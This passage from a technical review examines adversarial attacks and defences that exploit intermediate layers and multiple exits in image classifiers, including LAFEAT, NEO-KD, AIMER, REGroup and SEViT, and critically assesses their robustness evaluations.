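They then attacked the probes at layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53 one at a time, with 512 attacks at the same limit. Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero in every case. Attacks on early layers mainly affected early probes, and the same pattern held for middle and late layers. They describe this as roughly a three-way split and call the effect "adversarial layer de-correlation".

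The samples are large enough to show such a coarse pattern. For an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way with 128 images and about 4 with 512. The early probes start from a lower accuracy, so theirs has less room to fall, but comparing each probe's accuracy under attack with its accuracy on unaltered images accounts for this.

Each of these attacks targeted one head, so none of them tests resistance to a joint attack. Every head attacked alone fell to zero accuracy, so the results don't rule out a joint attack that fools all the heads on every image.

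A single-head attack at 8/255 may also have more budget than it needs. The last layer on its own fails at around 3/255, less than half that budget. An attack on that layer alone uses the excess to push the same head further, while a joint attack could use it against the other heads.

### Attacks that start from an intermediate layer

Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT* (2021), found intermediate layers useful for attacking a model's final output. They started from the idea that an error in a shallow feature should cascade, since later layers have to build complex features from incorrect simple ones. If attacks stayed near the layer they targeted, intermediate layers would be of little use against the final output.

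Their simplest test trained a head on one intermediate layer and ran PGD against that head alone. In an undefended wide residual network (WideResNet-32-10), they attacked the 17th convolutional layer and looked at the activations for CIFAR-10 aeroplane images. The attack disrupted features across the whole network and made the final outputs wrong. This conflicts with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that attacks on middle layers don't affect late layers. A defence can't explain the conflict, because neither network had one.

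Yu and colleagues also ran 100-step attacks on single residual blocks in seven defended CIFAR-10 models. Attacks on early blocks transferred very well to the final output, which surprised them. But these seven models are unusual among the 20 defended models they tested. For each of the seven, robust accuracy was at least 19 percentage points lower under AutoAttack (the fixed set of four attacks from Croce and Hein) than under standard PGD. For the other 13, the difference was at most 8.4 points.

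The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of the seven models and, for comparison, two of the others. The LAFEAT column is for the longest version of the full attack, described below.

| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.83 | 40.22 | 39.77 |
| Feature scattering | 69.01 | 36.64 | 35.94 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13 | 36.45 | 35.14 |
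| Sensible adversarial training | 59.93 | 34.22 | 33.33 |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68 | 13.42 | 11.09 |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.21 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 19.42 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| TRADES | 55.50 | 53.08 | 52.94 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.26 | 60.04 | 59.94 |

Gaps this large suggest gradient masking at the output. An attack that computes gradients from an intermediate head bypasses the masked part of the network, so it can succeed where PGD on the output fails. The strong transfer from early blocks may therefore reflect the weakness of the output's gradients as much as the link between depths.

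The difference in heads could also affect whether attacks carry over. Yu and colleagues averaged each channel of a layer over the whole image before the linear layer, while Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes gave a separate weight to every activation at every position. An attack on one of these probes can exploit position-specific weights that no later layer uses. To fool a head that uses only channel averages, an attack has to shift whole channels, and later layers are more likely to depend on those. This is a guess, which could be tested by training both types of head on the same network.

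### What LAFEAT adds to a strong attack

The full LAFEAT attack targets one intermediate head and the output together. It works as follows:

1. The attacker freezes the defended model, including the statistics in its normalisation layers, and trains a head on each residual block.
2. She picks the block whose head helps the attack most. In most of the models this was the second-to-last block, but for prototype conformity loss it was the sixth from the end.
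3. At each step, she divides the scores of the intermediate head and of the output by their respective margins, which prevents the rounding problem that Croce and Hein found. She then takes a weighted average of the two and follows the gradient of its loss.
4. Once the intermediate head is wrong, she drops it and puts all the weight on the output.
5. The attack succeeds when the output is wrong. If it fails, she tries other weights and then aims at each wrong class in turn.

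This attack is joint only in the sense that it optimises against two heads. It doesn't require both to be wrong at the end, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often an attacker could fool a self-ensemble. It does show that the gradient from an intermediate head can point towards errors at the output.

By that measure, the benefit is mostly small. On the median CIFAR-10 model, the longest version of LAFEAT measured robust accuracy 0.17 points lower than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was 2.33 points, for the stylized defence. On four CIFAR-100 models, the differences ranged from 0.09 to 0.19 points. The longest version of LAFEAT can use up to 100,000 passes through the network per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack, though a version limited to 6,000 passes did almost as well.

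These figures combine the effects of several changes, because LAFEAT also has a new loss, a shrinking step size and the search over wrong classes. Yu and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of these features on 14 defences. Whatever else the attack included, adding the intermediate head lowered accuracy more on average than adding any other feature. They also report that LAFEAT often needed orders of magnitude fewer steps than the best attack in AutoAttack. So intermediate heads seem to help an attacker find adversarial examples faster, but on well-defended models AutoAttack eventually finds nearly all of the same ones.

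They also tried defending the intermediate heads. They adversarially trained two WideResNet-32-10 networks, one in the usual way and one with extra heads that learned from adversarial examples along with the output:

| Test | Usual training | Extra heads trained too |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.56% | 83.53% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.06% | 47.17% |
| LAFEAT without the intermediate head | 41.21% | 41.50% |
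| LAFEAT with it | 41.05% | 41.26% |

Yu and colleagues read this as evidence that robust intermediate features make the whole network more robust. But they trained only one network of each kind, and the difference under attack is at most 0.29 points, which is less than the sampling error of about half a point on 10,000 test images. Only the gain on unaltered images is large. Both networks take their predictions from the output alone, so the test doesn't measure the effect of voting across depths.

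### Many blocks at once in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token collects information from the patches as it passes through a series of blocks, and the final classifier takes the class token from the last block as input. The class token has the same size after every block, so an attacker can apply the final classifier after any block and get a classifier at each depth.

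*On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) searches for one perturbation that works against all of these heads, with the aim of fooling other networks. Class tokens from early blocks do not suit the final classifier very well, so the method adds a small trained module, called token refinement, which mixes in information from the patch tokens and aligns the result with that classifier. The paper reports that the method significantly improves transfer to both convolutional networks and transformers, and to object detection and segmentation as well as classification.

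This is indirect evidence about attacks on several depths at once. If the heads at different blocks needed conflicting perturbations, combining their losses should have weakened the attack. The improvement suggests that some perturbations work at many depths and rely on features other networks share. But success on other networks doesn't measure how often every head of the attacked network fails on the same image. The heads also share one classifier, and their inputs are refined to fit it, which probably makes their gradients more alike than those of independently trained probes.

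Transfer in transformers does not fall steadily with distance between layers either. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) attacked the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer, at different layers and then tested classification and segmentation heads that read the last layer. The attacks targeted the features themselves, with no classifier at the attacked layer. All were the same size, equivalent to a typical pixel change of 1% of the full range. Attacks on the last layer did the most damage, as one would expect. Attacks on the middle layers did the least, which the paper does not explain.

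Attacks on early layers did no worse than attacks on middle ones, so distance alone does not explain how well attacks carry over. One possible reason is that the classifiers share a trunk, so a disturbance near the input affects every later computation. This cannot be the full explanation, because a disturbance in the middle also reaches the last layer, with fewer blocks left to correct it.

### Attacks on single layers, groups and the whole ensemble

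In the master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (TU Wien and ETH Zurich), Jabary (2025) repeated tests of this kind on the self-ensemble that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed. Jabary attacked heads at seven depths, numbered 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 52, first separately, then 20, 30 and 35 together, and finally attacked the ensemble's combined output. The thesis describes the backbone as a ResNet-50, but the Hugging Face model card for an earlier version of the reproduction lists ResNet-152.

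The tests covered eight training configurations, which are all the combinations of three techniques:

- random noise, shifts and contrast changes in the training images
- shuffling the order of the image copies at different resolutions that the network takes as input
- a few epochs of adversarial training with FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel once by the full limit in the direction that increases the loss

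Shuffling alone made the network less robust, and using all three techniques together gave the best results.

Jabary tested all eight configurations with FGSM, a weak attack because it takes only one step and cannot adjust as the gradient changes. Half of the configurations had been trained against this attack. With PGD, Jabary compared only two configurations, the one with all three techniques and the one with none, on CIFAR-10.

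FGSM lowered accuracy to around 25%, while PGD lowered it almost to zero, and the gap was largest at the last layer. The two attacks still produced similar patterns across the layers, which suggests that a weak attack like FGSM may be good enough to show where damage spreads, even though it badly underestimates how much damage is possible.

Training mattered just as much. Without adversarial training, noise and shuffling, accuracy could fall close to zero when PGD targeted the last layer or an intermediate one. With all three, the same attacks reduced accuracy only slightly. The PGD tests compared using all three techniques with using none, so they cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training. It is the most likely cause of the improvement, given its record in other work.

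The ensemble usually did better than the last layer alone, and Jabary found attacks aimed at the ensemble "generally ineffective". That is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because an attacker who knows the whole ensemble can also use an attack against a single head. If a direct attack does worse than that, it has missed adversarial examples that exist. A later section describes the results of attacks that other researchers designed for CrossMax, the rule this ensemble used to combine its heads.

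Jabary hoped for "zero-cost robustness", meaning state-of-the-art robustness from the architecture alone, but concluded that the self-ensemble did not reach it without adversarial training.

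## Does training the exits of a network to differ make it more robust?

Most of the experiments described so far measured how errors differed across a network's depths without trying to change those differences. When exits train together with the network, the training loss can also reward them for making different errors. The most thorough attempt at this combined it with adversarial training, so its results show what diversity adds to an established defence but show little about the effect of diversity alone.

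### How to attack several exits

An ordinary network has one loss for an attacker to raise, and a multi-exit network has one per exit. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, distinguished three attacks, all within the same perturbation limit:

- A single attack raises the loss of one chosen exit and ignores the others.
- An average attack raises the mean of all the exits' losses.
- A max-average attack runs a single attack on every exit in turn, then keeps the altered image with the highest mean loss.

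Write Lⱼ(x′) for the loss of exit j on the altered image x′. With N exits, the average and max-average attacks both look for a high value of

(L₁(x′) + … + L_N(x′)) / N

The average attack searches all images within the limit, while the max-average attack compares only N candidates. With a perfect search, the average attack's mean would always be at least as high. Real searches are imperfect, and the max-average attack sometimes does more damage.

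A high mean loss doesn't guarantee that every exit is wrong. An exit's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class, so it has no upper limit. Suppose one altered image produces losses of 6, 6 and 0.3 at three exits, and another produces 1.5 at each. The first image has the higher mean loss (4.1 against 1.5), but the third exit gives its correct class a probability of 74%. For the second image, every exit gives the correct class only 22%, so all three may be wrong.

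### Adversarial training for exits

Hu and colleagues used the three attacks for training as well as testing. For each training image, they computed an altered version, then minimised a weighted sum of every exit's losses on the original and the altered image. Like BranchyNet, the finished network uses the prediction of the first exit that is confident enough. It does not combine the exits' predictions.

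Diversity can make the network less robust under this stopping rule. If seven exits vote, an attacker has to fool several of them, but under the stopping rule she needs only one exit to be confidently wrong, as long as no earlier exit is confident enough to stop at. An exit with different weaknesses from the rest could therefore help a vote, but here it may just give the attacker another exit to target.

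The main test used a ResNet-38 with seven exits on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The columns of the table show which attack generated the training images, and the entries are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Trained on attacks on the last exit | Trained on average attacks | Trained on max-average attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.74 | 82.42 | 83.79 |
| Single attack on exit 2 | 5.58 | 66.67 | 63.11 |
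| Single attack on the last exit | 42.74 | 47.52 | 49.82 |
| Average attack | 9.14 | 42.09 | 43.32 |
| Max-average attack | 7.15 | 40.53 | 43.43 |
| Lowest result of all nine attacks | 5.58 | 40.53 | 43.32 |

The first network looks robust until an attacker targets its second exit. All its exits were trained on adversarial images, but these were computed only against the last exit, and training on them evidently did little to protect the second exit from attacks aimed at it. Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited transfer of attacks between exits, which made the network easier to fool because an adversarial image could leave at a poorly defended exit.

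Training on max-average attacks gave the best accuracy under attack, 43.32%, compared with 42.29% for an adversarially trained ResNet-38 with a single exit. The multi-exit network was about as accurate on unaltered images and needed 27% less computation. But the gain in robustness is only about one percentage point, and each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point if the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With MobileNetV2, a compact network, the gain was 0.07 points.

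The scoring also slightly overstates the multi-exit network's robustness. Hu and colleagues report the lowest of nine accuracies, one for each attack, so an image counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly under the most successful attack, even if another attack causes an error. Counting only the images classified correctly under all nine attacks could lower the reported accuracy but not raise it.

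They compare a multi-exit network to an ensemble whose members share weights, in which more sharing reduces both computation and diversity. However, their training loss does not reward diversity. Their results show that a network with several exits can be about as robust as a network with one, but not whether differences between the exits contributed.

### The two terms in NEO-KD

Ham, Park and colleagues (2023), in *NEO-KD*, started from Hu and colleagues' training method and tried to reduce transfer between exits. They used knowledge distillation, which trains one classifier (the student) to imitate the probabilities predicted by another (the teacher). These probabilities contain more information than the correct label, such as that a cat looks more like a dog than a truck. In NEO-KD the exits act as each other's teachers, and training has four steps:

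1. Compute an altered version x′ of the training image x with a max-average attack of seven PGD steps.
2. For each exit i, average its prediction on the original image with those of the exits directly before and after it. Call the result nᵢ. The first and last exits have only one neighbour each.
3. Divide the wrong classes at random among the exits. From exit i's own prediction on the original image, keep the correct class and the wrong classes assigned to that exit, set the other classes to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Call this the orthogonal label oᵢ.
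4. Train each exit to predict the correct label y on both images, and to imitate nᵢ and oᵢ on the altered one.

The loss for one image is the sum over all exits of

ℓ(fᵢ(x), y) + ℓ(fᵢ(x′), y) + γᵢ[α · ℓ(fᵢ(x′), nᵢ) + β · ℓ(fᵢ(x′), oᵢ)]

where fᵢ is the prediction of exit i and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the prediction equals the target. Ham and colleagues set α to 3 and β to 1. The weight γᵢ was 1 at every exit for CIFAR-10, and 1.5 at the later exits for datasets with more classes.

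In an invented example, a network has three exits and four classes, and the image shows a cat. Each exit keeps one wrong class. Probabilities are listed in the order cat, dog, truck, ship.

| Exit | Prediction on the original image | Wrong class kept | Orthogonal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05 | dog | 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | truck | 0.93, 0, 0.07, 0 |
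| 3 | 0.80, 0.14, 0.02, 0.04 | ship | 0.95, 0, 0, 0.05 |

No wrong class has a positive probability in the labels of two exits, so the labels of any two exits are orthogonal once the cat entries are left out. This is meant to keep an attack that pushes exit 1 towards "dog" from pushing exits 2 and 3 the same way. Each exit keeps three wrong classes on CIFAR-10 (ten classes, three exits) and 14 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes, seven exits).

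**The loss asks for less diversity than these labels suggest.** Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the three terms for the altered image can be merged. When γᵢ is 1, they equal five times the cross-entropy with a single target,

(y + 3nᵢ + oᵢ) / 5

The orthogonal label therefore makes up a fifth of what each exit learns from the altered image. The neighbour average makes up three fifths, and it is similar for all exits because neighbouring averages include some of the same predictions. In a network with three exits, all three averages include exit 2's prediction.

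The random assignment weakens the effect further. Ham and colleagues draw a new assignment in every epoch (one pass through the training data), because a fixed one could bias the classifier. In the example, exit 1 might keep "dog" in one epoch and "truck" in the next. Averaged over all assignments, its orthogonal label is 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.03 each for truck and ship. "Dog" is also the most likely wrong class in the averaged labels of the other two exits. Over a long training run, the orthogonal labels may mostly train the exits to be more confident in the correct class, with little effect remaining from the latest assignment. This follows from the form of the loss, but the paper does not test it experimentally.

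### Robust accuracy by dataset and exit

Ham and colleagues tested NEO-KD mainly on MSDNet, an architecture designed to have exits. The most informative baseline has the same exits and the same adversarial training, but no distillation. The table gives the average robust accuracy (%) over the exits, first for the baseline and then for NEO-KD. The attacks used 50 PGD steps, except for the average attack on CIFAR-100, which used 100.

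| Dataset | Exits | Limit | Max-average attack | Average attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 0.3 | 94.15 → 94.49 | 92.75 → 93.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 8/255 | 45.91 → 48.30 | 40.04 → 44.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 8/255 | 27.12 → 28.96 | 18.05 → 22.82 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5 | 2/255 | 31.84 → 33.30 | 27.61 → 30.56 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 2/255 | 30.45 → 32.37 | 25.58 → 29.98 |

NEO-KD does better on every dataset, and the gain is larger against the average attack. It does not seem to sacrifice ordinary accuracy, which fell by 0.16 points on MNIST and rose by 0.49 on Tiny-ImageNet.

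The gains are uneven across exits. Under the max-average attack on CIFAR-100, NEO-KD added only 0.33 points at the first exit but 3.28 at the fifth and 3.77 at the seventh. A simpler method, which teaches only the last exit to give the same prediction on the altered image as on the original, did better than NEO-KD at the last exit, with 29.08% compared with 28.54%. On CIFAR-10, it reached 51.82% at that exit, compared with NEO-KD's 50.71%.

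Later exits were often less robust than earlier ones, although they use more layers. In the CIFAR-100 baseline, robust accuracy fell from 28.34% at the third exit to 24.77% at the seventh. Ham and colleagues found that attacks on later exits raise the total loss more, so an attacker who maximises the mean loss concentrates on those exits. Their tests that attacked one exit at a time fit this explanation. On images that the whole baseline network classified correctly, these attacks fooled the first exit 82% of the time and the last exit 80%, so the last exit is not inherently weaker.

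As a remedy, Ham and colleagues combine the exits' predictions in a second test. Each image stops at the first sufficiently confident exit, and the network averages that exit's prediction with those of the exits before it. Against the average attack on CIFAR-10, the baseline reached at most 41.21% accuracy, which NEO-KD matched with 48% less computation. The baseline's second exit alone had already reached 41.42% under the same attack, so averaging did not make the baseline more robust than its best single exit.

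Some of the advantage may also come from tuning. Ham and colleagues tried 13 pairs of values for α and β and kept the pair with the highest adversarial test accuracy. The two figures they quote for that pair are also their main CIFAR-100 results. The training attack also made a large difference. When they trained on average attacks instead of max-average ones, NEO-KD's accuracy against the average attack on CIFAR-100 fell from 22.88% to 15.63%.

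### Does the orthogonal term help?

To find out which part of NEO-KD produces the gain, Ham and colleagues trained networks with only one of the two new terms. These are the robust accuracies against the average attack on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 38.00% | 41.42% | 40.70% | 40.04% |
| With the neighbour term | 40.01% | 42.67% | 40.23% | 40.97% |
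| With the orthogonal term | 37.26% | 41.10% | 38.68% | 39.01% |
| With both | 41.67% | 45.38% | 45.54% | 44.20% |

Used alone, the orthogonal term made every exit less robust, but it added 3.23 points when combined with the neighbour term. If the two effects added up, the full method would reach 39.94%, so almost all of the gain comes from an interaction between the terms.

Ham and colleagues suggest that the terms complement each other, with the neighbour term providing good predictions to imitate and the orthogonal term reducing dependence between exits. This is plausible because an orthogonal label discards most of the information about wrong classes, and the neighbour average restores it. But the orthogonal label might also help by making targets more confident. A useful control would give all exits the *same* random subset of wrong classes. The labels would be just as sparse but no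 longer orthogonal, so any remaining difference would be due to diversity. The published ablation lacks this control and covers one dataset and one attack.

They also compared three ways to form the teacher's prediction. Imitating only the exit's own prediction on the original image gave 40.49%, averaging all exits gave 40.06%, and averaging neighbours gave 44.20%. They conclude that too few teachers give poor targets and too many make the exits dependent on each other. However, the 44.20% result is for the full method, which includes the orthogonal term, while the neighbour term alone reached 40.97%. It is unclear from the description whether the other two variants also included the orthogonal term. If they did not, the fair comparison is with 40.97%, and the advantage of using neighbours shrinks to 0.5 to 0.9 points.

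### What the transfer maps show

Ham and colleagues also measured cross-layer transfer on CIFAR-100. For each network, they selected the images that all seven exits classified correctly, attacked one exit at a time with 50 PGD steps, and recorded how often each exit failed. The table shows their results averaged over all seven attacks. The last column is the failure rate of the other exits divided by that of the attacked exit.

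| Training | Attacked exit fails | Other exits fail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 77.2% | 23.7% | 0.31 |
| Last exit teaches all others | 74.6% | 33.4% | 0.45 |
| With the neighbour term | 65.1% | 22.8% | 0.35 |
| NEO-KD | 60.8% | 20.1% | 0.33 |

The clearest change is in the second row. Multi-exit networks often use the last exit as the teacher for all the others, because this improves accuracy on ordinary images. Here it raised transfer by almost ten points, while attacks succeeded about as often as before on the exit they targeted. Training the exits to match the same teacher seems to make them fail together. Under the average attack, these networks were also slightly less robust on average than the baseline on CIFAR-10 (39.71% against 40.04%), but slightly more robust on Tiny-ImageNet.

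The evidence that NEO-KD makes exits more diverse is much weaker. The transfer rate fell by 3.6 points compared with adversarial training alone, but the success rate on the attacked exit fell by 16.4 points. The ratio of transfer rate to success rate was therefore slightly higher than in the baseline, so the lower transfer rate could mean only that each exit has become harder to fool. The orthogonal term lowered this ratio from 0.35 to 0.33, which undoes part of the increase caused by the neighbour term. These comparisons are approximate because the set of images that all exits classify correctly differs between networks.

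Attacks also transferred less often to more distant exits, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan found for probes on a frozen network. In the baseline, an attack on the first exit fooled the second on 29% of images and the seventh on 13%. An attack on the seventh fooled the sixth on 36% and the first on 16%. So even with a shared trunk and joint training, most attacks on one exit do not fool a distant one. The maps do not include a rate for fooling all seven exits at once.

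### Weak versions of strong attacks

Ham and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 test with other attacks, all of which targeted the exits' average loss or a similar average. With 100 PGD steps, the baseline's accuracy was 18.05% and NEO-KD's was 22.82%, almost the same as with 50 steps. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which reduces the average margin over all exits, the accuracies were 36.49% and 39.35%. Under AutoAttack, they were 37.98% and 39.35%.

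AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so it should leave accuracy no higher than PGD does. But NEO-KD's accuracy was 39% under AutoAttack and 23% under PGD. The likely reason is that the adapted attacks count an image as adversarial only if it fools all seven exits. If an image fools six exits and the software discards it, those six exits are counted as correct. Ham and colleagues acknowledge that their adapted versions are relatively weak.

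NEO-KD's results under AutoAttack and under Carlini and Wagner's attack are identical to two decimal places at every exit. Two such different attacks are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one set of results may be a copy of the other. Neither set is strong evidence that NEO-KD would withstand a well-designed adaptive attack. The PGD results are more credible, but they may still overstate robustness because the attacker does not know which exit will make the prediction.

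### Attacking the exits that make the prediction

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, measured how much difference this makes. They trained a ResNet-18 with four exits on CIFAR-10 and always used the third exit for predictions. With AutoAttack at 8/255, the robust accuracy depended heavily on the exits that the attacker targeted:

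| Exits attacked | Accuracy of exit 3 |
|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 80.15% |
| Exit 2 | 74.28% |
| Exit 3 | 42.41% |
| Exit 4 | 59.34% |
| All four (average attack) | 56.49% |

The third exit's accuracy was 55.92% under the max-average attack, 13.5 points higher than when the exit was attacked directly, so the max-average attack overstated its robustness. Xu and colleagues call this attack-defence mismatch. It occurs when an attack targets fewer exits than the defender uses, which leaves some untouched, or more exits, which wastes part of the attack on unused predictions.

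Xu and colleagues' evaluation, AIMER, treats the choice of exits as a game in which the attacker is unsure which exits will make the prediction. A network with L exits has 2^L − 1 possible groups of exits, so four exits give 15 groups. Xu and colleagues estimate the accuracy for every pairing of attacked and predicting groups on a small sample of images. The attacker then targets the group that minimises expected accuracy, given how often the defender uses each group.

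They used AIMER to re-test two earlier training methods. For Hu and colleagues' method, on a five-exit network for recognising house numbers, robust accuracy after 20 steps of PGD was only modestly lower with AIMER (42.30%) than with the max-average attack (43.53%). Chen and colleagues' (2022) method limits the weights of the exits' classifiers. On an MSDNet for CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 48.96% with the max-average attack but 40.47% with AIMER. A single attack on the last exit reduced it to 42.31%, so an evaluator who tried all three older attacks would have found most of this drop.

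Xu and colleagues list NEO-KD among the methods whose evaluations have this flaw, but they did not re-test it. The flaw clearly matters for NEO-KD's accuracies at individual exits, which were measured under attacks spread over all the exits, because an attacker who knows that the network will use exit 3 should attack exit 3. NEO-KD's transfer maps include attacks on the exit being tested, and there it beat the baseline by a wide margin, with a failure rate of 61% against the baseline's 77%. Its advantage therefore probably isn't just a product of the mismatch between the attack and the exit tested, but it looks more like greater robustness at each exit than greater diversity between exits.

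We found no independent re-test of NEO-KD, but a full search of the papers that cite it might find one. The most useful re-test would compare networks trained with and without the orthogonal term, attacking each exit directly and then the combined prediction.

### Other training methods and random exits

*Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020), which predates NEO-KD, diversifies parallel paths through a network instead of exits at different depths. It constrains the paths to be orthogonal so that they can correct features that an attack has disturbed, and it adds a second loss to enlarge the margins. The published version, *Towards robust neural networks via orthogonal diversity* (2024), reports stronger robustness across several datasets and attacks, and further gains when combined with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Larger margins help against attacks whether or not the paths differ,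 so we can't tell from the overall gain how much orthogonality contributes.

Other research on exits is moving towards training them to agree. *SAFE-KD* (2026) distils one teacher into every exit and also trains shallow exits to match deeper ones. The goal is reliable early stopping, and agreement helps because a prediction that changes from exit to exit is a poor basis for stopping. NEO-KD's maps suggest that such training could make attacks transfer more easily between exits, but NEO-KD used the network's own last exit as the teacher, and the effect may differ with a separate one.

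Xu and colleagues tried to benefit from differences between exits without training for them. Their defence, NEED, chooses a group of exits at random for each prediction, with probabilities that maximise accuracy against the best-informed attacker in their game. The attacker knows these probabilities but not the group that the defender will draw. Tested with 20-step PGD and AIMER, all on adversarially trained networks, it gave these robust accuracies:

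| Defence | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-exit network | 49.82% | 43.35% |
| Multi-exit network, last exit only | 50.65% | 42.33% |
| Multi-exit network, random groups (NEED) | 52.77% | 45.32% |

Choosing an exit at random added between two and three points over always using the last exit. This small gain comes directly from the limited transfer of attacks between exits. It depends on keeping each draw secret, so a defender who always averaged the same exits would not get it.

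The same paper also tested NEED without adversarial training, on a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. The network classified 91.30% of unaltered images correctly. With randomly chosen exits, its robust accuracy was 1.70% against 20-step PGD and 0.29% against AutoAttack, compared with 0.11% and 0.00% for an ordinary network.

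## Does combining existing layers' predictions resist attack?

A network's layers react differently to an attack even when training doesn't reward diversity. Several defences add heads to a trained network and combine their predictions, on the theory that an attack on the output leaves earlier layers mostly undisturbed. Their apparent robustness depends heavily on what the attacker knows. The published attacks on two of them, REGroup and SEViT, targeted the original network and not the added heads. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their own ensemble directly, which is a much harder test.

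### REGroup: ranking the classes at each layer

Tiwari, Madan and colleagues (2020), in *REGroup*, turned the last five layers of a pretrained ImageNet network into classifiers without training any weights. A linear probe learns boundaries between classes. Their classifiers are generative instead, which means that each one records what a layer's activations usually look like for every class and then checks which record fits a new image best. The method has five steps:

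1. At each layer, take the values before the activation function, which would set the negative ones to zero. For each feature map, add up the positive values over the whole image, and separately add up the sizes of the negative ones.
2. Divide each of these two lists by its total. The layer now describes the image with two probability distributions over its feature maps.
3. For each class, average the distributions of 50 training images that the network classifies correctly, with more weight on the images it is more confident about.
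4. For a new image, measure how far its distributions are from each class's average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and rank the classes from nearest to farthest.
5. Give a class at rank R a score of M − R points, where M is the number of classes. The class with the most points over all ten rankings (two per layer) is the prediction.

The last step is the Borda count, a voting rule from elections. It uses only how each layer ranks the classes, so a layer with an extreme score for a wrong class gets no extra weight. Tiwari and colleagues cite research that found the rule robust to manipulation.

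With 1,000 classes, though, one layer can still outweigh the others. If four layers rank the correct class first and the attacker's target fifth in both of their rankings, the correct class leads by 4 points in each of eight rankings, or 32 in total. But if the fifth layer ranks the target first and the correct class 18th in both of its rankings, the target gains 17 points in each, or 34, and overtakes the correct class, even though a simple majority vote would have given the right answer.

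Tiwari and colleagues tested REGroup on up to 10,000 images that the original network classified correctly. The attacked rows in the table cover only images that the network's ordinary output misclassified after the attack, so that output has 0% accuracy in every attacked row.

| Images | REGroup on ResNet-50 | REGroup on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88% | 76% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 48% | 46% |
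| Carlini and Wagner's attack (L2) | 40% | 38% |
| SPSA, a gradient-free attack | 71% | 58% |
| Boundary attack, also gradient-free | 50% | 50% |
| PGD until the network is 90% confident, any size | 21% | 19% |

These results measure how often an attack on the last layer transfers to a vote over the last five layers. On ResNet-50, the vote misclassified 52% of images under PGD, but it already misclassified 12% of the unaltered images, so the attack accounts for about 40 percentage points. The last row suggests that an attacker can also fool the other layers by pushing the output further. But that attack had no size limit, so its larger perturbations may have caused some of the errors.

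Tiwari and colleagues present the results for gradient-free attacks as evidence that REGroup does not mask gradients. But those attacks evidently targeted the ordinary output too, since it fails on every image they produced. The results therefore don't show whether an attacker who targeted REGroup would run into misleading gradients. There is reason to think she would, because rankings change in jumps. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the Borda count unchanged, with a gradient of zero. An adaptive attacker would replace the rankings with something smooth, such as the sum of the divergences over all five layers, and optimise that.

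The same problem affects the comparison with other defences. On the full ImageNet validation set with PGD at 16/255, REGroup had 22% accuracy. BaRT, which applies random transformations to the input, had 16% or 36% depending on the number of transformations. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 with added denoising layers had 49%. The published tests of BaRT include attacks that average the gradient over its random transformations, so BaRT was tested against an attacker who knew about the defence, whereas REGroup was not. REGroup also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 66%.

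### SEViT: early blocks that outvote the output

Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022), in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, used the early blocks instead. They found that an attack on a vision transformer moved the tokens further in later blocks. They therefore attached heads to the first five of twelve blocks and took a majority vote of these five and the original output. Each head is a small four-layer network that reads the patch tokens, because the class token in early blocks contained too little information about the label.

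The experiments covered two binary classification tasks, detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays and diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The table shows accuracy on the retinal photographs. The limit of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 is close to 8/255.

| Attack | Original transformer | SEViT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.64% | 85.62% |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 16.53% | 80.97% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 0.0% | 77.64% |
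| AutoPGD, 0.03 | 0.0% | 79.03% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 9.00% | 78.33% |

AutoPGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, is a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically. Making its perturbation limit ten times smaller hardly changed SEViT's accuracy, which was 77.36% at a limit of 0.003. This makes sense if an attack on the output barely changes the early heads' predictions, since five heads can outvote the one that fails. On this task, SEViT loses a lot of accuracy on unaltered images, misclassifying about one in seven. On chest X-rays, accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 96.38% to 94.64%, and accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack rose from 47.83% to 93.62%.

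The attacker in these tests has full access to the original transformer but does not know that the added heads exist. Almalik and colleagues call this a grey-box setting and leave attackers with complete knowledge to future work. They expect that choosing some of the five heads at random for each prediction would help against such attackers, but they tested this only in the grey-box setting.

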